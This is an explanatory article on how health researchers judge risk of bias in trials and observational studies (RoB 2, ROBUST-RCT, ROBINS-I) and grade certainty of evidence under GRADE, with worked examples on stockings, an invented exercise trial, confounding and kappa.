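# Risk-of-bias assessment and the GRADE framework: how confidence in research findings is graded and whether automated systems can do it

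## What does it mean to grade confidence in a finding?

Grading confidence in a research finding means using a published method to judge how far people can trust it, then assigning it one of a few named levels. Health researchers first assess the risk of bias in each study, which is the chance that flaws in its design or conduct have pushed one of its results systematically away from the true effect. They then rate the certainty of the evidence from all the studies of one outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. The standard risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials is RoB 2, from Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews health research. The certainty rating usually follows GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a framework that guideline panels and health agencies use when deciding which treatments to recommend.

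### Random error and bias

Suppose a nurse measures a patient's blood pressure with a cuff that reads 4 points too high. The true pressure is 130, but readings vary from minute to minute, so any single one might be 126 or 143. If the nurse averages a hundred readings, this variation, called random error, mostly cancels out, and the average comes to about 134. The remaining 4-point error is bias, which more readings would not reduce.

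A study's result can be wrong because of random error or bias. Cochrane explains the difference in an archived edition of its handbook by imagining many repeats of the same study. Random error makes the results differ from each other, while bias makes them wrong on average.

A common source of bias in studies of treatments is the way people end up on one treatment rather than another. In a non-randomised (observational) study, researchers compare people who got a treatment with people who did not, and doctors and patients made that choice for their own reasons. If doctors gave a new drug mainly to fitter patients, those patients would have done better anyway. This is called confounding. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets what. Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2024) explain in *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* that successful randomisation stops known and unknown predictors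 of the outcome from influencing the assignment, so the groups start with the same prognosis on average. A small trial can still get an uneven split by chance. Randomisation also doesn't prevent bias that arises later, such as when patients drop out or the people measuring the outcome know who got the drug.

### Pooling studies and stating the effect

One study rarely settles a question, so researchers write systematic reviews, in which they search for every study on the question using a method fixed in advance and appraise what they find. Many reviews include a meta-analysis, which statistically pools the studies' results and gives more weight to the more informative ones. This produces a best estimate of the effect and a 95% confidence interval around it. If researchers could repeat the whole process many times without any bias, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect.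 More participants generally make the interval narrower.

The estimate itself comes in two forms. A relative effect compares the two risks as a ratio. An absolute effect is the difference between them, and it depends on how much risk people ran to begin with:

risk with treatment = baseline risk × risk ratio

absolute reduction = baseline risk × (1 − risk ratio)

*Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.75. It lowers a baseline risk of 80% to 60%, a reduction of 20 percentage points, but lowers a baseline risk of 20% to 15%, a reduction of 5 points. Meta-analysts usually pool the ratio, because ratios tend to vary less from one population to another, and then convert it to an absolute change. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points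 out that patients care about the absolute change, and that a "50% reduction" can mean a fall from 40% to 20% or from 2% to 1%.

### What the confidence interval leaves out

A result can have a narrow interval and still be untrustworthy. A good example is the model table Schünemann and colleagues use, from a Cochrane review of compression stockings on long flights.

| Outcome | Evidence | Effect of stockings (95% confidence interval) | Certainty | Reason for a lower grade |
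|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in a deep vein, without symptoms | 9 studies, 2,637 people | Risk ratio 0.10 (0.04 to 0.26) | High | None |
| Clot in a surface vein | 8 studies, 1,804 people | Risk ratio 0.45 (0.18 to 1.13) | Moderate | Interval includes no difference and a small increase |
| Swelling, scored 0 to 10 | 6 studies, 1,246 people | 4.7 points lower (4.5 to 4.9 lower) | Low | Unvalidated scale, unblinded scoring |

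Swelling has the lowest grade in the table, although its very large effect and narrow margin of error make it look like the best-established finding on the statistics alone. Nobody had validated the swelling scale, and the scoring was not blind to who had worn the stockings. If that knowledge influenced the scores, the estimate would be wrong even though data from 1,246 people made it very precise.

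*GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) makes the general point that a confidence interval captures only part of the uncertainty in a finding. Statisticians calculate the interval from things like sample size and the variation within and between studies. The calculation does not account for flaws in the studies, participants or outcomes that differ from the ones in question, or unfavourable studies that were never published. Each of these could justify a wider interval, but there is no accepted way to compute how much wider. Grading therefore uses structured human judgement to assess the uncertainty the calculation misses together with the uncertainty it captures.

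### Three judgements that people confuse

Assessors judge the risk of bias for each result of a study rather than for the study as a whole, because a flaw can bias one result but not another. If everybody in a trial knows who got the real treatment, the trial may give a poor answer about pain, which patients report themselves, and a good one about deaths. Assessors speak of "risk" because they cannot measure whether bias is present, according to Cochrane's training slides, *Background to risk of bias assessment in randomized trials* (2019). Some flaws do no harm, and a well-run study can still give a biased answer. Assessors therefore look for methods that are known to reduce the risk.

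The certainty of the evidence is graded separately for each outcome, across all the studies of that outcome, which is how a single review of stockings could produce three different grades. Risk of bias is one of five possible reasons for lowering the grade. The others are inconsistency (studies that disagree), indirectness (studies of a somewhat different question), imprecision (too much random error) and publication bias (missing studies). Even flawlessly conducted trials can therefore provide low-certainty evidence if they are small or contradict each other. Older papers call certainty the "quality" of the evidence, which is easy to confuse with the quality of the studies.

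The strength of a recommendation is a judgement about what to do. Under GRADE, a panel recommends for or against a treatment, either strongly or conditionally ("weakly" in some guidelines). *Nature of the evidence base and approaches to guide nutrition interventions*, a position paper from the Academy of Nutrition Sciences, explains that most patients should follow a strong recommendation, while a weak one leaves room for patients to choose differently according to what they value. The panel considers costs, harms and feasibility as well as evidence. In the stockings review, none of the 2,821 participants died, had a clot in the lung or had a deep clot with symptoms. In lower-risk travellers, stockings cut symptomless clots from about 10 per 1,000 to 1 per 1,000. A panel could be highly certain of that benefit and still hesitate to recommend that every passenger buy stockings.

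According to *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), panels should generally make strong recommendations only when certainty is high or moderate. When certainty is low, they should make a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

### The four grades and their wording

Each grade has a definition and standard wording. The definitions below follow *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS*, a protocol for nutrition guidelines, and the wording follows Santesso and colleagues.

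| Grade | Meaning | Standard wording |
|---|---|---|
| High | Very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate | "X reduces the outcome" |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate but could be substantially different | "X likely [or probably] reduces the outcome" |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different from the estimate | "X may reduce the outcome" |
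| Very low | The true effect is likely to be substantially different from the estimate | "The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X" |

None of these definitions contains a number. Certainty is a continuum, as the nutrition protocol notes, and dividing it into four levels is somewhat arbitrary.

The GRADE Working Group's *What is GRADE?* uses a newer definition of certainty, which is how certain reviewers are that the true effect lies on one side of a particular threshold or within a particular range. Reviewers might be highly certain that a drug does some good, but only moderately certain that it does enough good for patients to notice. The same data would then receive two grades, so a grade of "moderate" means little unless reviewers state the threshold or range it applies to.

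The wording conveys the size of the effect and the certainty about it separately. Reviewers take the size from the best estimate and account for the confidence interval in the certainty grade. Santesso and colleagues give the example of a treatment that raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, where 1 point matters to patients. The interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2 and the certainty is low. The standard wording is that the treatment may increase quality of life, although many authors would report "no effect" because the interval includes zero. Had the estimate been 0.3, the wording would be that the treatment may have little to no effect, which is also a low-certainty finding.

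Santesso and colleagues tested the wording used to express certainty in workshops and in a 2018 survey with 110 respondents, and analysed the answers of the 91 who did not belong to the project. When the survey used "likely" for low-certainty evidence, 52% found it unacceptable, which is some support for keeping that word for moderate certainty. "Appears" was dropped after half rejected it, including a few who thought it sounded supernatural. "Suggests" was rejected by 57%, yet "the evidence suggests" stayed on the list as an alternative to "may". Some respondents complained that "may" could equally be read as "may or may not". The larger weakness is that respondents, most of them methodologists, rated only whether a sentence was acceptable, and nobody tested how likely an ordinary reader thinks something is after reading "likely".

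### Where the methods came from

The GRADE Working Group began in 2000 as an informal collaboration of people unhappy with the existing systems for grading evidence in health care, which were so numerous that they caused confusion. By 2008, Guyatt, Oxman and colleagues (2008) described the approach as an emerging consensus in *GRADE*, a paper in the British medical journal *BMJ*. Tools for assessing single studies developed over the same period. Higgins and colleagues presented Cochrane's first risk-of-bias tool in the *BMJ* in 2011, and Sterne, Savović and colleagues (2019) published its replacement in *RoB 2*.

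GRADE guidance built up over two decades in separate papers, and it became badly organised and partly out of date. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt, 2025) gives this as the reason for starting again with a shorter statement. The result, Core GRADE, is a series of seven *BMJ* articles that opened with an overview, *Core GRADE 1* (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025).

The GRADE Working Group counts more than 120 organisations in over 20 countries that now endorse or use GRADE, including the World Health Organization and NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England. Cochrane requires it in its own reviews of treatments. The Working Group discourages people from modifying the method and sets minimum conditions for anyone who claims to have used it. These include considering every GRADE domain explicitly and grading each important outcome separately.

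### Measuring whether assessors agree

Grading confidence depends on judgement, and two competent people can judge the same evidence differently. Cochrane advises that two people should ideally grade the evidence independently and then reach a consensus. Researchers usually report how well such pairs agree before discussion using kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Take two assessors who read the same 100 trials and label each one "low risk" or "not low". They agree on 70. That sounds respectable, but some agreement would turn up even if neither had opened a single paper. Each assessor calls 60 trials low risk. Had they dealt out their labels at random in those proportions, both would have said "low" for 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 of the trials and both "not low" for 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Chance agreement is therefore 0.52. Kappa takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it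 by the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than luck.

Suppose the same pair assesses a different set of trials, and each rates 90 out of 100 as low risk, with agreement on 84. Chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. Kappa has fallen by more than two thirds even though raw agreement has risen by 14 points.

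The low kappa is partly an effect of arithmetic. When nearly every trial gets the same label, chance alone produces most of the agreement and leaves little room to do better, so kappas from different sets of trials are hard to compare. But the low kappa also reflects a real problem, because the two assessors agree that 82 trials are low risk yet disagree on 16 of the 18 that at least one of them rated as worse. Anyone relying on them to catch flawed trials should be worried, despite the 84% agreement.

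Gwet's coefficient, a common alternative, uses an estimate of chance agreement that falls when one label dominates. Here the estimate is 0.18 instead of 0.82, so the same pair scores about 0.80.

Kappa also depends on how responses are categorized. For instance, RoB 2's questions allow both "yes" and "probably yes", and Higgins and colleagues recommend counting them as the same response when calculating kappa. For ordered scales, such as the four GRADE levels, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a disagreement between high and moderate as less serious than one between high and very low.

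## How is one randomised trial judged?

Assessors using RoB 2 judge a single numerical result from a trial, such as the risk ratio for death at one year. They first record the result, the two treatments it compares and the documents they have consulted, ideally including the trial's protocol and registry entry as well as the published article. Each result needs its own assessment. Sterne and colleagues point out that even two results for the same outcome can carry different risks of bias, because researchers often analyse the same data in more than one way.

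### Assignment and adherence

People in trials don't always take the treatment they were randomly assigned, so reviewers have to decide which effect they want to know. The effect of assignment is the difference it makes to put people in the treatment group, whether or not they go through with the treatment. The effect of adhering is the difference it makes to follow the treatment as the protocol describes. In the tool's full guidance, *Revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, Higgins, Savović and colleagues (2019) suggest that a health service deciding whether to start a screening programme needs the effect of assignment. A person deciding whether to be screened may care more about the effect of adhering.

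An intention-to-treat analysis estimates the effect of assignment by keeping everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned. Regrouping people by the treatment they received, to estimate the effect of adhering, loses the benefit of randomisation. One example in the guidance is SPORT, a trial of surgery for slipped discs in the lower back. After two years, only 60% of the patients assigned to surgery had undergone it, and so had 45% of those assigned to other care. The intention-to-treat analysis found no evidence of a difference in pain or physical function. The regrouped analysis favoured surgery, but the patients who had surgery differed substantially at the start from those who did not. Better methods of estimating the effect of adhering exist, but they need strong assumptions and trials rarely use them, so most reviews assess the effect of assignment.

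### How answers become judgements

Assessors using RoB 2 must judge a trial in all five bias domains and may not add others. For the effect of assignment to an intervention, the domains contain 22 signalling questions, which are narrow and mostly factual. Assessors answer each with "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", though some questions apply only after a particular answer to an earlier one. "Yes" and "probably yes" lead to the same judgement, but assessors use "probably" when they have inferred the answer instead of finding firm evidence.

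Assessors answer "no information" when the report lacks the relevant details and a guess would be unreasonable. If an experienced trials unit ran a large trial and published it in a journal with strict word limits, they would usually answer "probably yes" to the question about random assignment even if the article didn't describe the method. Articles often omit such details. In one review cited in the guidance, articles adequately reported how upcoming assignments were kept secret for 45% of 876 trials in journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting standard, and for 22% of 1,520 trials in other journals.

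An algorithm converts the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement of low risk of bias, some concerns or high risk of bias. The algorithms are explicit enough that *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns them into fixed logical rules for checking language models' answers. Human assessors can override any proposed judgement if they give a reason. "Risk of bias" means the risk of a bias large enough to matter to the conclusions. A high judgement in one domain makes the whole result high risk, so in the Cochrane handbook Higgins and colleagues advise assessors to check that the problem is that serious, and to override the algorithm if it isn't.

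### An invented trial

Suppose researchers randomise 1,000 older people with knee arthritis to three months of supervised exercise or to usual care, 500 to each. A remote computer service makes the assignments, and the groups start out similar in age, weight and pain. The trial is unblinded, so everyone knows who is exercising. The researchers registered a detailed protocol before they began.

Eighty people (8%), 40 from each group, drop out before the three-month visit, and most of them say the journey is too hard. The other 920 all rate their knee pain from 0 to 10 at that visit, and the exercise group reports less pain. The researchers follow these 920 people until the end of the year, and 10 in the exercise group and 14 in the usual-care group die by then. A review team wants to know how being assigned to exercise affects pain and death.

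### Domain 1: the randomisation process

- 1.1 Was the sequence of assignments random?
- 1.2 Did the trial conceal each assignment until the person had enrolled?
- 1.3 Do differences between the groups at the start suggest a problem?

Concealment matters because a doctor who knows the next assignment can hold a frail patient back until the assignment changes. Trial staff have found out assignments early by opening unsealed envelopes and holding thin ones up to a bright light. Differences between the groups are evidence of such interference only if they are too large to be explained by chance. In a 1948 trial of anticoagulants after heart attacks, doctors gave the drugs to patients admitted on odd dates. The trial included 589 patients from odd dates and 442 from even ones, which suggests that doctors were steering patients towards the new treatment.

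The algorithm proposes high risk if the people enrolling patients could foresee assignments, or if the report does not cover concealment and the groups look suspiciously different. It proposes low risk if concealment was sound and there is no sign of a non-random sequence or of suspicious differences between the groups. In all other cases it proposes "some concerns".

In the exercise trial, a remote service generated and concealed the sequence and the groups were similar, so both results are at low risk.

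### Domain 2: deviations from the intended treatment

- 2.1 Did participants know which treatment they were getting?
- 2.2 Did their carers, or the people delivering the treatment, know?
- 2.3 If anyone knew, did the trial context cause departures from the intended treatment?
- 2.4 If so, were these likely to affect the outcome?
- 2.5 If so, were they balanced between the groups?
- 2.6 Did the researchers use a suitable analysis to estimate the effect of assignment?
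- 2.7 If not, could this have changed the result substantially?

"Trial context" is probably the hardest phrase in the tool. It covers things that happen only because people are in a trial. For instance, someone who feels unlucky to be in the usual-care group might pay for exercise classes. Stopping exercise out of boredom doesn't count, because the person would probably have done the same outside a trial. Stopping a drug because of its side effects doesn't normally count either.

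The algorithm has separate judgements for deviations and analysis, and the worse of the two becomes the judgement for the domain. For deviations, the risk is low if nobody knew the assignments or if the trial context caused no departures from the intended treatment. The judgement is "some concerns" if assessors think such departures were balanced or unlikely to affect the outcome, or if they have no information about whether any happened. Otherwise, the risk is high. For analysis, a suitable method gives low risk. An unsuitable one gives "some concerns" if it could not have changed the result much, and high risk otherwise.

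If 150 people in the exercise group stopped attending, as some patients would outside a trial, and the researchers' records of other treatments show nothing unusual in either group, the answer to question 2.3 is "probably no". The researchers analysed everyone with outcome data in their original groups. Leaving out people without outcome data is acceptable here because the next domain covers missing data. Both results are therefore at low risk of bias in this domain, even though the trial was unblinded.

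The judgement would change if the review team wanted to estimate the effect of adhering to the intervention. That version of the domain has six questions, and the 150 people who stopped would count as a problem under it. An intention-to-treat analysis does not correct for their stopping, so the algorithm would propose a high risk of bias for the same data.

### Domain 3: missing outcome data

- 3.1 Are data available for all, or nearly all, participants?
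- 3.2 If not, is there evidence that the missing data did not bias the result?
- 3.3 If there is no such evidence, could the chance of an outcome being missing depend on its true value?
- 3.4 If so, is that likely?

In a depression trial, for example, the most depressed patients may be the least likely to come back for the final visit. The remaining patients would then make the group look healthier than it is. Nobody can check this directly without the missing patients' final scores.

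There is no standard percentage at which missing data become a problem. Data count as available for "nearly all" participants if the missing people could not have made an important difference to the result, whatever happened to them. For a measurement on a scale, such as pain, data from 95% of participants are often enough. For events such as deaths, assessors compare the number of people missing with the number of events. Higgins and colleagues describe a group of 1,000 people in which 18 of the 900 with data died, a mortality of 2%. If 20 of the 100 missing people also died, the true mortality would be 3.8%.

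The risk of bias from missing outcome data is low if the data are nearly complete, if further analysis shows that the result holds up under plausible assumptions about the missing people, or if the data are missing for a reason unrelated to the outcome, such as a broken measuring device. Otherwise, assessors choose "some concerns" if it is possible but not likely that whether an outcome is missing depends on its true value, and "high risk" if this is likely or they cannot tell. Signs that it is likely include the groups having different proportions of missing data or different reasons for it.

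The exercise trial has pain scores for only 92% of its participants. It also doesn't know whether 80 people died, far more than the 24 known deaths. There were 10 known deaths in the exercise group and 14 in the other group. If five of the missing people in the exercise group had died and none in the other group, the totals would be 15 and 14, and the apparent benefit would disappear. The researchers ran no analysis to test this. People in severe pain or poor health may also find it harder to travel, so whether an outcome is missing could depend on its true value.

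However, both groups lost the same number of people for similar reasons. The review team answers "probably no" to question 3.4, which gives both results a rating of "some concerns". Another team could reasonably answer "probably yes", which would give a rating of "high risk". For death, the researchers could have avoided the problem by checking a national death register for everyone who dropped out.

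### Domain 4: measurement of the outcome

- 4.1 Was the method of measurement inappropriate?
- 4.2 Could measurement have differed between the groups?
- 4.3 If there is no sign of either problem, did the people assessing the outcome know who received which treatment?
- 4.4 If so, could this knowledge have influenced their assessment?
- 4.5 If so, is it likely that it did?

Measurement can differ between groups without anyone intending it. If a new drug causes headaches, the people taking it may have more brain scans, and the scans may turn up more harmless tumours. The drug would then appear to cause tumours.

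The risk of bias is high if the method of measuring the outcome was inappropriate or differed between the groups. If the method was sound, the risk is low when outcome assessors didn't know the group assignments, or when knowing them could not have affected the assessment. If knowing them could have affected it, the judgement is "some concerns" when influence is unlikely, and high risk when it is likely or there is no information. If reviewers can't tell whether measurement differed between the groups, a judgement that would have been low becomes "some concerns".

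The judgements for pain and death differ here. For pain, the participants are the outcome assessors, even if a blinded interviewer writes down their scores. They all know which group they are in, and this could influence how they rate their pain. To decide whether it probably did, the review team has to judge what the participants expected. Under the guidance, influence is likely when a trial compares acupuncture with no treatment and participants report their pain at the end of the course. The exercise trial is similar, because one group has just put in three months of work while the other received nothing new. The review team therefore answers "probably yes" and rates the pain result at high risk of bias.

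The people who recorded the deaths may also have known the assignments, but deciding whether someone has died does not depend on opinion. The answer to question 4.4 is therefore "no", and the result for deaths is at low risk of bias.

Many outcomes fall between the two. Reading an X-ray takes some judgement, so using an unblinded reader would raise at least some concerns. The date a patient leaves hospital is easy to record accurately, but a doctor who believes in the new treatment may send patients who receive it home sooner.

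### Domain 5: selection of the reported result

- 5.1 Did the researchers follow an analysis plan that they had finalised before they saw unblinded outcome data?
- 5.2 Did they probably choose this result from several measurements of the outcome because of what it showed?
- 5.3 Did they probably choose it from several analyses for the same reason?

Researchers who measure pain on two scales at three time points have six results to choose from. If they publish only the most impressive one, it will probably exaggerate the benefit. Registering a trial in advance protects against this only if the registry entry specifies the scale and the time point, not just that the trial will measure "pain".

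The algorithm proposes high risk if the researchers probably selected the result in either way. It proposes low risk if they finalised their plan in time, followed it, and probably did not select the result in either way. It proposes "some concerns" in every other case.

The exercise trial's protocol named the 0-to-10 pain scale at three months, deaths at one year and the method of analysis. The article matches it, so both results are at low risk. If the researchers had also measured an outcome they never reported, such as depression, these two judgements would not change. Reviewers deal with unreported outcomes when they assess the whole body of evidence, because the missing data would bias the pooled result for depression but not this trial's pain result.

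### The overall judgement

| Domain | Pain | Death |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation process | Low | Low |
| Deviations from the intended treatment | Low | Low |
| Missing outcome data | Some concerns | Some concerns |
| Measurement of the outcome | High | Low |
| Selection of the reported result | Low | Low |
| **Overall** | **High** | **Some concerns** |

The overall judgement follows these rules:

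- **Low risk of bias:** the result is at low risk in every domain.
- **Some concerns:** at least one domain raises some concerns, and no domain is at high risk.
- **High risk of bias:** at least one domain is at high risk, or several domains raise some concerns "in a way that substantially lowers confidence in the result".

The last clause overlaps with the rule for "some concerns", and the guidance doesn't specify how many domains with "some concerns" make a result "high risk". Suppose the review team had decided that knowing the assignments was unlikely to affect people's pain scores. The pain result would then have "some concerns" in two domains, and the team would have to choose between "some concerns" and "high risk" overall. Huang and colleagues use a formal rule that takes the worst domain judgement as the overall judgement, which removes this discretion.

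Assessors can also record the expected direction of the bias if they have a clear reason to predict one. For pain in this trial, the bias would probably favour exercise.

### The 2011 Cochrane tool

Cochrane introduced its first risk-of-bias tool in 2008 and updated it in 2011. Assessors read about the trial, judged the risk of bias in each domain as low, high or unclear, and supported each judgement with a quotation or a written explanation. The tool had no signalling questions or algorithms.

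Sterne and colleagues give several reasons for replacing the earlier tool. Users found some domains confusing, particularly those on missing data and selective reporting, and disagreed about whether an unblinded trial was automatically at high risk. Many review teams applied the tool in non-standard ways. They rated few trials as low risk and many as unclear, which could mean either that the trial was poor or that the article left out details. RoB 2 has no "unclear" option, and its developers expected more results to be rated low risk, especially those from unblinded trials. They also hoped that narrower questions would help assessors agree, and later studies have tested whether they do.

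### ROBUST-RCT

The newer tool has critics of its own. Wang, Keitz and colleagues (2025), in *Development of ROBUST-RCT*, argue that RoB 2 has become too complicated for the junior researchers who often do the assessments. They object to its algorithms and to unfamiliar terms such as "trial context". Their alternative has six core items:

- random generation of the sequence
- concealment of assignments
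- blinding of participants
- blinding of healthcare providers
- blinding of outcome assessors
- outcome data left out of the analysis

Each item has two steps. For the first five items, assessors record whether the safeguard was in place, from "definitely yes" to "definitely no", then judge the resulting risk of bias, from "definitely low" to "definitely high". In a trial of newborn babies, for instance, the participants are not blinded, but this makes no difference. In the exercise trial, the answer for blinding of outcome assessors would be "definitely no" for pain, and the risk of bias would be "probably high". If the people recording deaths also knew the assignments, the answer for death would again be "definitely no", but the risk would be "definitely low". A team can give the first step to junior members and the second to someone more experienced.

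This is easier to follow than RoB 2, and it shows readers whether two assessors disagree about what happened in the trial or about whether it mattered. But some of the difficulty moves to other decisions. For missing data, a review team can set its own percentage limits, so the exercise trial's 8% might pass in one review and fail in another. The team can instead test whether the pooled result of all the trials holds under pessimistic assumptions about the missing people. None of the core items covers selective reporting. There are also eight optional items, including one for analyses that regroup people by the treatment they received.

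The evidence that ROBUST-RCT is easy to use comes from a small test. Fifteen junior reviewers each applied a draft to one trial while talking through their reasoning. Four of the first five gave wrong answers on intention-to-treat analysis, so the developers dropped that item from the core list and revised the one on missing data. The later testers, at most ten people, answered the core items correctly, as judged by agreement with two of the developers.

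Guyatt, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Core GRADE 4*, think ROBUST-RCT suits Core GRADE better than RoB 2 because it is simpler, though Guyatt and Wang also led its development. They credit RoB 2 with a clear process that reflects how bias arises, and with versions for two designs that ROBUST-RCT doesn't cover: trials that randomise whole groups, such as schools, and trials that give each participant both treatments in turn. They let each review team decide how many high-risk items make a whole study high risk. One review of stomach-bleeding prevention in intensive care using ROBUST-RCT set the number at one.

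## How does the type of study affect the grade?

Reviewers using GRADE give a body of evidence a starting grade based on the type of study. *Core GRADE 4*, by Guyatt and colleagues, starts evidence from randomised trials at high certainty and evidence from non-randomised studies at low certainty. Problems in any of the five GRADE domains can then lower the grade, and a few features of non-randomised studies can raise it. Most non-randomised studies are cohort studies, which follow people who did and didn't get a treatment, or case-control studies, which compare the past treatment of people who did and didn't develop the outcome.

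### Residual confounding

Non-randomised studies start at low certainty because of residual confounding, the differences in prognosis that remain between the groups after researchers adjust for the differences they measured.

Suppose 1,000 older people take a vitamin that has no effect, and 1,000 others don't. Over the next few years, 5% of fit people and 20% of frail people die. The vitamin appeals to people who look after themselves, so more of the people taking it are fit.

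| Group | Fit people | Frail people | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 800 (40 die) | 200 (40 die) | 80 (8%) |
| No vitamin | 500 (25 die) | 500 (100 die) | 125 (12.5%) |

The risk ratio is 0.64, which makes the vitamin appear to prevent more than a third of deaths. If the researchers had recorded frailty, they could compare equally frail people, and the apparent benefit would disappear. If they had recorded only age, a rough guide to frailty, adjusting for it would remove just part of the false benefit.

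### When reviewers can rate up

*What is GRADE?*, a guide on the BMJ Best Practice website, describes rating up as rare. The usual reason is a large effect. Guyatt and colleagues advise reviewers to consider rating up one level if the risk ratio is above 2 or below 0.5, and two levels if it is above 5 or below 0.2. They base this advice on modelling in which confounders strong enough to explain such effects were unlikely.

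The vitamin example shows why. Frailty quadruples the risk of death and is far more common in the group not taking the vitamin, but the risk ratio only falls to 0.64. With 20% of the vitamin group frail, about 73% of the other group would have to be frail to bring the ratio down to 0.5. No imbalance in frailty could push it below 0.2, because even if everyone taking the vitamin were fit and everyone else were frail, the ratio would be 5% divided by 20%, or 0.25.

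Reviewers should consider rating up for a large effect only if they haven't already rated the studies down for bias and the confidence interval excludes effects smaller than the cut-off. In one systematic review, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of babies who slept on their backs (confidence interval 2.98 to 6.68). The whole interval is above the cut-off of 2, so reviewers can rate the evidence up one level, to moderate. Some effects, such as that of insulin in diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, are so dramatic that nobody has thought a formal study worthwhile.

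A dose-response gradient, in which larger doses go with larger effects, is another reason to rate up. Confounding can also produce a gradient, which weakens this evidence. Murad, Verbeek and colleagues (2023), in *GRADE guidance 38*, give the example of coffee and pancreatic cancer. Compared with people who drank no coffee, the relative risk was 2.1 for those who drank one or two cups a day, 2.8 for three or four cups and 3.2 for five or more. Later studies that followed people forward in time found that coffee was not the cause. Murad and colleagues attribute the association to smoking, which causes pancreatic cancer and is more common among coffee drinkers.

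But on the figures they cite, smoking can't be the whole explanation. People who smoked 40 cigarettes a day had a relative risk of 2.1, so smoking couldn't produce a higher figure than that even if all the heaviest coffee drinkers smoked that much and none of those who drank no coffee smoked. Chance or some other bias must account for the rest. The figure of 3.2 is also well above the cut-off for a large effect, so passing that cut-off doesn't guarantee that an effect is real.

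Murad and colleagues advise reviewers to rate the evidence up by at most one level for a dose-response gradient, and only after checking that the gradient is credible. The two most important checks are whether the researchers analysed the gradient properly, which requires at least three doses, and whether confounding could explain it.

Reviewers can also rate up the certainty of evidence when plausible confounding would work against the observed effect. Suppose doctors give a drug mainly to their sickest patients, and those patients still do better than the rest. The confounding would make the drug look worse than it is, so the real benefit is probably at least as large as the estimate. SUPPORT Summaries' *Judgements about the quality of evidence* applies the same reasoning to safety. If every plausible bias would exaggerate a harm and a study still finds little or none, an important harm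 is unlikely. Guyatt and colleagues left this reason out of Core GRADE, which keeps only large effects and dose-response gradients as reasons to rate up.

### Studies with no comparison group

Some studies include only people who received the treatment. Reviewers start these at low as well, and almost always rate them down to very low, because nobody can tell what would have happened without the treatment.

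The exception is a harm that almost never happens to people who haven't had the intervention. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy as outpatients. Within 30 days, 1.64 per 1,000 went into hospital with intestinal bleeding and 0.85 per 1,000 with a perforated bowel. People who haven't had a colonoscopy very rarely suffer either in any given month, so confounding could explain few of these cases, and a comparison group would have added almost nothing. A well-conducted study of this kind can provide high-certainty evidence of the harm, although it has only one group.

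### ROBINS-I

ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomised Studies of Interventions), which dates from 2016, is the most detailed of several tools for judging the risk of bias in a non-randomised study. Its developers released Version 2 in November 2024 and a revised draft covering cohort studies a year later, *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies* (Sterne, Mathur and colleagues, 2025). As with RoB 2, assessors judge one result at a time and answer signalling questions.

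Before looking at any study, assessors list the confounding factors that matter for the review's question, which takes knowledge of the subject. Making the list in advance stops them from simply accepting whatever the researchers adjusted for.

Assessors then briefly check each result to identify studies that aren't worth assessing in full. If the researchers didn't try to control for confounding, and the potential for it is serious enough to rule the result out, assessors judge the result to be at critical risk of bias and stop. They also stop if the method of measuring the outcome was inappropriate.

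If the result passes, assessors describe its "target trial", the hypothetical randomised trial that the study is meant to imitate. The trial doesn't have to be ethical or feasible, so it could assign people to start smoking. Bias is then the difference, apart from random error, between the study's result and the result this trial would have given.

The 2024 release had seven bias domains. The 2025 draft has six, because the developers dropped the one on deviations from the intended treatment and moved the relevant issues into the domain on confounding.

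| Bias domain | Example of a problem |
|---|---|
| Confounding | People taking a vitamin were fitter to begin with |
| Classification of interventions | A clinic destroys treatment records when patients die, so researchers count them as untreated |
| Selection of participants | A study of folic acid and birth defects includes only live births, though both affect whether a pregnancy ends in one |
| Missing data | People in poor health miss the first visit and drop out of the analysis |
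| Measurement of the outcome | Treated patients see a doctor more often, so doctors find more of their illnesses |
| Selection of the reported result | Researchers publish only the subgroup with the most striking result |

Version 2 introduced algorithms that turn the answers in each domain into a proposed judgement of low, moderate, serious or critical risk. Some questions now have "weak" and "strong" answers that lead to different judgements. In the vitamin study, assessors would have listed frailty as a confounder in advance and found that the researchers adjusted only for age. When asked whether the study controlled for all important confounders, they would answer "weak no" if age is so closely related to frailty that little confounding remains, and "strong no" if the remaining confounding is probably substantial.

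Assessors also consider "negative controls", which are analyses that should show no effect. For example, if people taking a vitamin were less likely to die in house fires, they probably differed from people not taking it in ways the researchers had missed.

As with RoB 2, the overall judgement is normally the worst of the domain judgements, though several problems together can lead to a worse overall judgement, and assessors can override the algorithms. Meta-analyses should generally exclude results at critical risk of bias.

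In practice, most results from non-randomised studies will be at moderate risk of bias or worse. The best possible judgement for confounding is "low risk of bias (except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding)", because nobody can rule out uncontrolled confounding. Low risk is also unlikely for selective reporting, because researchers rarely publish an analysis plan for a non-randomised study.

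### Immortal time

Version 2 also adds questions about immortal time, a period in which people in one group cannot have the outcome because of how the researchers defined the groups.

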